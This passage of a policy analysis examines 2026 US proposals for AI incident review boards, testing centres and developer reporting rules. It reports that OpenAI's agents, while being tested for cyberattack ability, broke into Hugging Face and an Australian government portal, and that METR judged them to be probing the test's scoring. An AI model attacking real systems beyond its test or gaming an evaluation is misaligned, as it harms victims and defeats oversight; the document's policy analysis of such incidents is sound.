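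The best argument for executive orders is speed. Trump signed the June order 16 days before Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, and the agencies could start work at once. Obernolte called the legislative process "frustratingly slow". His bill is the second attempt in two years to give the centre a statute, even though the first also won committee approval and neither would impose anything on companies.

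Testing methods also change quickly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They could miss a serious mistake along the way. A law that prescribed tests in 2024 might have locked in the older approach. This is a good reason to keep testing methods out of a statute, but not to avoid a statute. H.R. 9363 would establish the centre and its purposes and leave most technical choices to its staff.

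Supporters of a statute point out that everything in the current system is optional. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. Companies can also limit what private evaluators see or stop using them. Logan Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are setting up their own evaluations and hiring outsiders to do the rest.

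Critics of the current system also worry about political control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration should publicly explain its decisions about these models but was not doing so. He argued that treating model safety as a national security matter favours executive discretion and secrecy. This objection also applies to the American AI Security Act, because the NSA would carry out the reviews.

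Transformer makes a more modest case for writing CAISI into law. It argues that a statute would help protect the centre from political pressure and a hostile administration, and that the stability might attract better staff. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says that with $20 million a year, CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports AI safety work.

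Bullock expects long quiet periods in AI lawmaking, followed by bursts of new laws when something frightening happens. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Obernolte cited the attack the next day as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. Within three months the administration had produced an accord and a task force, while H.R. 9363 was still awaiting a House floor vote.

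## 2026: the bills for an AI incident review board

Hugging Face runs a website where AI developers share models and datasets. In July 2026 it reported that someone had broken into its systems. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, and the two models had attacked a real company.

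OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" and promised to keep reviewing it with Hugging Face and share the findings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). OpenAI published a report in August, as did METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

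These reports gave the public an explanation within weeks, faster than the CSRB ever did. But OpenAI held the most important evidence, the records of what its agents had done. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reported that AI companies give groups such as METR and Redwood limited access and set the scope, terms and time frame. Such a group cannot force a company to hand over a document, and it has a reason to be tactful if it wants to be invited back. Neither problem is known to have distorted the Hugging Face reports, but readers have no way to check whether either did.

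Companies also decide when to tell their victims. On 23 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. The breach happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. An independent investigator could have asked why OpenAI took so long to notice the breach and then weeks more to report it.

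The 2021 executive order still allowed the homeland security secretary to convene the CSRB for incidents like these, but by July 2026 its seats had been empty for 18 months.

### Senator Markey's independent board

Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026. He argued that the public was learning about AI-enabled attacks "piecemeal" and that companies had little incentive to disclose their failures. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several, so his argument is stronger as a complaint that companies control what the public learns, since nobody outside them knows how many failures they have not disclosed.

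The design resembles the NTSB's. The president would appoint five members with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and evidence. Its own staff of engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts would make it close to the full-time civilian agency that Tarah Wheeler recommended to the Senate in 2024. It could not regulate companies and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

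The board would investigate major incidents that affect federal civilian systems or other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, but Hugging Face is a private company, and much would depend on whether the board counted a site that so many AI developers use as part of critical infrastructure. The Australian breach would be less likely to qualify because the victim was a foreign government, even though the agents belonged to an American company. A bill aimed at AI incidents could avoid this problem by covering any serious break-in by an American developer's model, wherever the victim is.

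Markey's board would also review near misses, meaning unauthorized attacks that someone "narrowly averted", along with weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Near misses matter more for AI agents than for ordinary hacking. If an agent leaves its test environment and its developer stops it before it reaches anyone else, there is no victim to complain and only the developer knows. The bill would set up a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting such events. A company could still stay silent to protect its reputation, but anonymity makes reporting less risky, and an engineer could file a report as an individual.

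Companies are likely to object that whatever they tell the board will end up in a lawsuit. Under Markey's bill, the board would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault, but litigants might still be able to use its report against a company. Congress went further for the NTSB and barred litigants from using its accident reports in damages suits. Neither Johnson nor ExecutiveGov reported a similar bar in Markey's bill.

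The risk to companies grew in October, when senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would extend the main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to people who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A review board would need to find out what the developer knew and when, which a prosecutor would also have to prove.

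If Congress passed both bills, a company's lawyers would have good reason to limit what its engineers told the board. Subpoenas would help, though an engineer who feared prosecution could refuse to testify. Congress could bar litigants from using the board's conclusions and let prosecutors and plaintiffs gather the underlying facts themselves, as they do after a plane crash. Congress would also need to decide whose investigation comes first. The NTSB can lose its priority if someone may have acted deliberately, but that test is hard to apply to an AI agent that attacked a company without anyone telling it to.

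A second concern is that a public report on how an agent broke in could teach others to repeat the attack. The CSRB published its Microsoft report about ten months after the intrusion. An AI board could likewise wait until companies had fixed the flaws, and put dangerous technical details in a classified annex. Some details, such as how to get a model to attack, may stay dangerous longer than those of a software flaw.

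Too much secrecy would defeat the board's purpose. If it could classify an entire report, the public would again have to rely on the company's account. The government already tests models' hacking ability in a classified process, and the centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its assessments.

### The ROOT CAUSE Act and its home in CISA

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, linked the bill's timing to that month's series of technology outages.

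The board would find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI or cyber terrorism, and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. It would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The bill also sets rules on membership, conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material. The board could open a review by majority vote and would have to choose cases using published criteria.

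Several of these terms match changes to the CSRB that Andrew Garbarino, who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, requested from DHS in March 2025. The majority vote would let members open a review without waiting for the homeland security secretary or the president. DHS's 2023 bill would have required a two-thirds vote.

Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor ExecutiveGov reported that the board could issue subpoenas, though the rules on access to information might include some power to compel. Garbarino opposed subpoenas for the CSRB while conflicts of interest remained unresolved, and the new conflict rules might satisfy him. The press accounts also leave unclear who would appoint the members, whether Congress would authorize money for the board, and whether the bill has a sunset clause.

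Placing the board in CISA is the most questionable part of the design, because the agency has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* quotes Don Bacon, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on military cyber operations, saying "this administration has weakened CISA". ITPro reports that five Democrats have written to ask GAO to find out which programmes the cuts damaged, because "little is known" about their effects.

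A review board would need experienced incident investigators and people who understand how AI agents work, and CISA is short of both. A companion to Luttrell's bill, Representative Vince Fong's BRIDGE AI Act, might help. It would set up a CISA pilot programme to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. But the pilot is unlikely to replace hundreds of people, and the board would compete for recruits with the teams that defend government networks. It would be safer to give the board its own staff positions and its own line in the yearly spending act.

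Extra money would not solve the trust problem that Jeff Greene described after the Salt Typhoon review, when companies hesitated to talk to CISA's incident responders. The ROOT CAUSE Act would again put investigators and responders in the same agency. If Congress keeps that arrangement, it could require CISA to get a victim's permission before giving the board anything the victim told its responders.

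CISA might also have to investigate itself. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, CISA helps decide which AI models need government scrutiny. If a model that the government had examined was later involved in a serious attack, the board would have to ask whether CISA, its host, had missed something. Markey's board could face a milder version of this conflict, because it would coordinate with the commerce secretary, whose department runs the centre that tests AI models. But the board would be outside that department, and its remit expressly includes gaps in federal oversight.

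Using CISA would be faster than creating a new independent agency, because CISA already has offices, security clearances, lawyers and a budget. A new agency would have to obtain all of these, and it could not do much until the president had nominated members, the Senate had confirmed them and Congress had provided money. The Chemical Safety Board waited more than seven years for its first appropriation, and Markey's board would also need up to five Senate confirmations.

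| | CSRB | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order, plus the homeland security secretary's power to set up advisory committees | Statute | Statute |
| Host | DHS, with support and money from CISA | None: independent, but coordinates with the commerce secretary | CISA |
| Appointment | CISA's director, in coordination with a DHS under secretary | The president, with Senate consent; five-year terms; at most three of five members from one party | Unclear |
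| Removal | DHS, by memo | The president, probably at will after *Trump v. Slaughter* | Probably whoever appoints the members |
| Power to compel | None | Subpoenas | Unclear |
| What can trigger a review | A decision by the secretary or the president | Major incidents and near misses within the board's remit | A majority vote, under published criteria |
| Own money | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duty to publish | The secretary had to pass the advice to the president; DHS published all three reports | Public reports with findings and recommendations | Selection criteria; unclear for reports |

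### How an administration could stop a review half-way

Suppose a board has spent four months investigating a break-in by a company's AI agents and has begun a draft, and the administration wants to stop the investigation. The three designs differ in how many steps that would take and how many people would have to agree.

One person could end a CSRB review in a day, and the Salt Typhoon review ended that way in January 2025. The acting secretary's memo dismissed the board's members, who had been doing much of the investigating themselves. The administration did not have to cancel the review, give a reason connected to it or decide what would happen to the evidence. The order that created the board stayed in force, and nobody violated it.

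Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, the easiest way to disable the board would depend on who appoints its members. If the homeland security secretary or CISA's director appoints them, a memo could probably dismiss them all, as one did with the CSRB. The secretary would still have a legal duty to maintain the board, so members of Congress would have a much stronger argument for replacements than they have had for the CSRB. But they might wait a long time, as the case of CISA's statutory advisory committee suggests.

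An administration could also stop the review without dismissing anyone. CISA's leaders could move the analysts working on it to other jobs and tell the board about the agency's real staff shortage. Or the appointing official could wait for terms to end and choose members who would vote to close the case. A lawsuit would probably not save the review, because the members would decide by vote which incidents to take up. A judge might find that the law required DHS to have a board, but would struggle to find that it required the board to finish a particular case. The bill provides for regular congressional oversight, which would at least make it harder to abandon a case quietly.

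Markey's bill would make shutting down the board slower and more visible. A president could dismiss the members one by one, since a removal clause would probably not protect them after *Trump v. Slaughter*. But the staff would remain and could keep analysing records, as the NTSB's investigators did after Trump fired two of its members. To stop them, the administration would need to lay them off, install a chair who would reassign them, or persuade Congress to end their funding. Congress has repeatedly refused requests to close the much smaller Chemical Safety Board.

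But a president might be able to block a report without stopping the staff. NTSB members vote on the probable cause, and if Markey's board works the same way, its staff could complete a report that nobody had the authority to adopt. If the quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a vote, were three, dismissing three of the five members would block the report even if the other two wanted to publish it. The president could then delay nominating replacements. A company under investigation might also stop cooperating if nobody was left to issue a subpoena.

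Congress could reduce this risk with a short provision requiring the staff to publish the factual record by a set date if the board had no quorum. That would not replace a finding on the cause, but it would preserve the evidence. Katie Moussouris warned about the Salt Typhoon review that interview notes alone cannot convey everything, and permanent staff who had attended the interviews could pass on the rest to new members.

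### Reports from the companies

A review board can investigate only the incidents it knows about. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, House members introduced two bills that would require developers to report incidents.

The first was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers to be able to shut their models down immediately. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause "catastrophic harm". Nextgov/FCW reported that the bill also covers mandatory incident reports and forensic records. The records provision could help investigators as much as a subpoena would, because a subpoena cannot recover logs that a company never kept.

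Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the second bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its original co-sponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would apply to the largest developers of the most advanced models, with requirements that vary by developer size. Developers would have to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report serious safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Department could also suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reported.

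The FRONTIER Act is a standalone version of one part of the Great American AI Act, the wide-ranging draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines AI broadly enough to include any system that improves its performance with data. The FRONTIER Act limits which companies it covers based on how much they spend on AI research and development. This spares small developers the paperwork, but a serious incident involving a smaller company's model could go unreported.

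Incident reports and auditors would not replace an investigation. A company would write its own report, probably while it was still working out what had happened, and it would choose and pay its auditor. The auditor would mainly check whether the company followed its procedures. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators also needed to know whether procedures that looked sound as written had failed, and why.

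Anthropic's disclosure that its models had also caused breaches strengthened the case for mandatory rules. Trahan responded by calling for hearings and wrote that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system". She has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarised. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for developers when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state AI laws that are less strict, whereas the original would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules.

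Critics of a new board can reasonably ask how many bodies are needed. The Senate heard in 2024 that at least 14 government entities already reviewed cyber incidents, and the 2026 bills would add more. In July Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) published a bill that would give the commerce secretary 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members chosen by officials including CISA's director. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking flaws in AI systems.

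Most of these proposals would collect reports, track flaws or give general advice on risks. Reconstructing a single failure from evidence that a company would rather withhold is a different job. The complaint about duplication is much fairer when applied to reporting. A company whose agent broke into a power utility might have to report to CISA under the 2022 incident-reporting law once its rule takes effect, report again under the FRONTIER Act, and decide whether to notify NIST. A single shared report, which the receiving agency had to pass to the review board, would remove most of the extra work.

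Congress would also gain little from passing both Markey's bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act. Two boards would ask the same engineers the same questions, and companies could play one against the other.

A reporting law that leaves the details to an agency could take years to produce its first report. CISA's rule under the 2022 law is more than a year overdue. A review board should therefore have its own ways of learning about incidents, through victims, researchers and staff at AI companies, instead of waiting for a reporting system that might not exist yet.

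### The new Congress

Any of the bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Luttrell and Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act less than seven weeks before that date. Some of its text could survive as part of a larger bill, but party leaders have not publicly committed to including it in one.

Democrats will then control both houses. They won at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That improves the prospects of Markey's approach, because Democratic committee chairs will decide which bills get hearings. The Republican bill might also return in some form, because its aims overlap with what Democrats have asked for since the CSRB lost its members.

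Trump will still be president, and he has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI. Senate Democrats would have 56 seats and need four Republicans to end debate on most bills. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto if every member voted. Republicans could more easily support a board that could investigate but not regulate than the FRONTIER Act, especially if the board's sponsors kept the two proposals separate. Garbarino said that the four House Republican bills of 18 November, including the ROOT CAUSE Act, supported the administration's efforts on AI security, but he did not say that Trump would sign them.

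In November, House Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Moran, the Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, started a stopgap, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the cause and advise Congress. It has no subpoena power, so it would depend on voluntary cooperation, as the CSRB did, and its members have far less time for technical work than the CSRB's did.

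Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and from January their Democratic chairs could investigate the Hugging Face attack without a new law. Democrats have said their oversight will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. It is less clear which committee would lead. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, now the incoming House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but in November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. Committee chairs would choose cases and witnesses partly for political reasons, and companies would have less reason to be candid in televised hearings than in private interviews with investigators. A committee's investigation also ends with the Congress that began it, in this case in January 2029.
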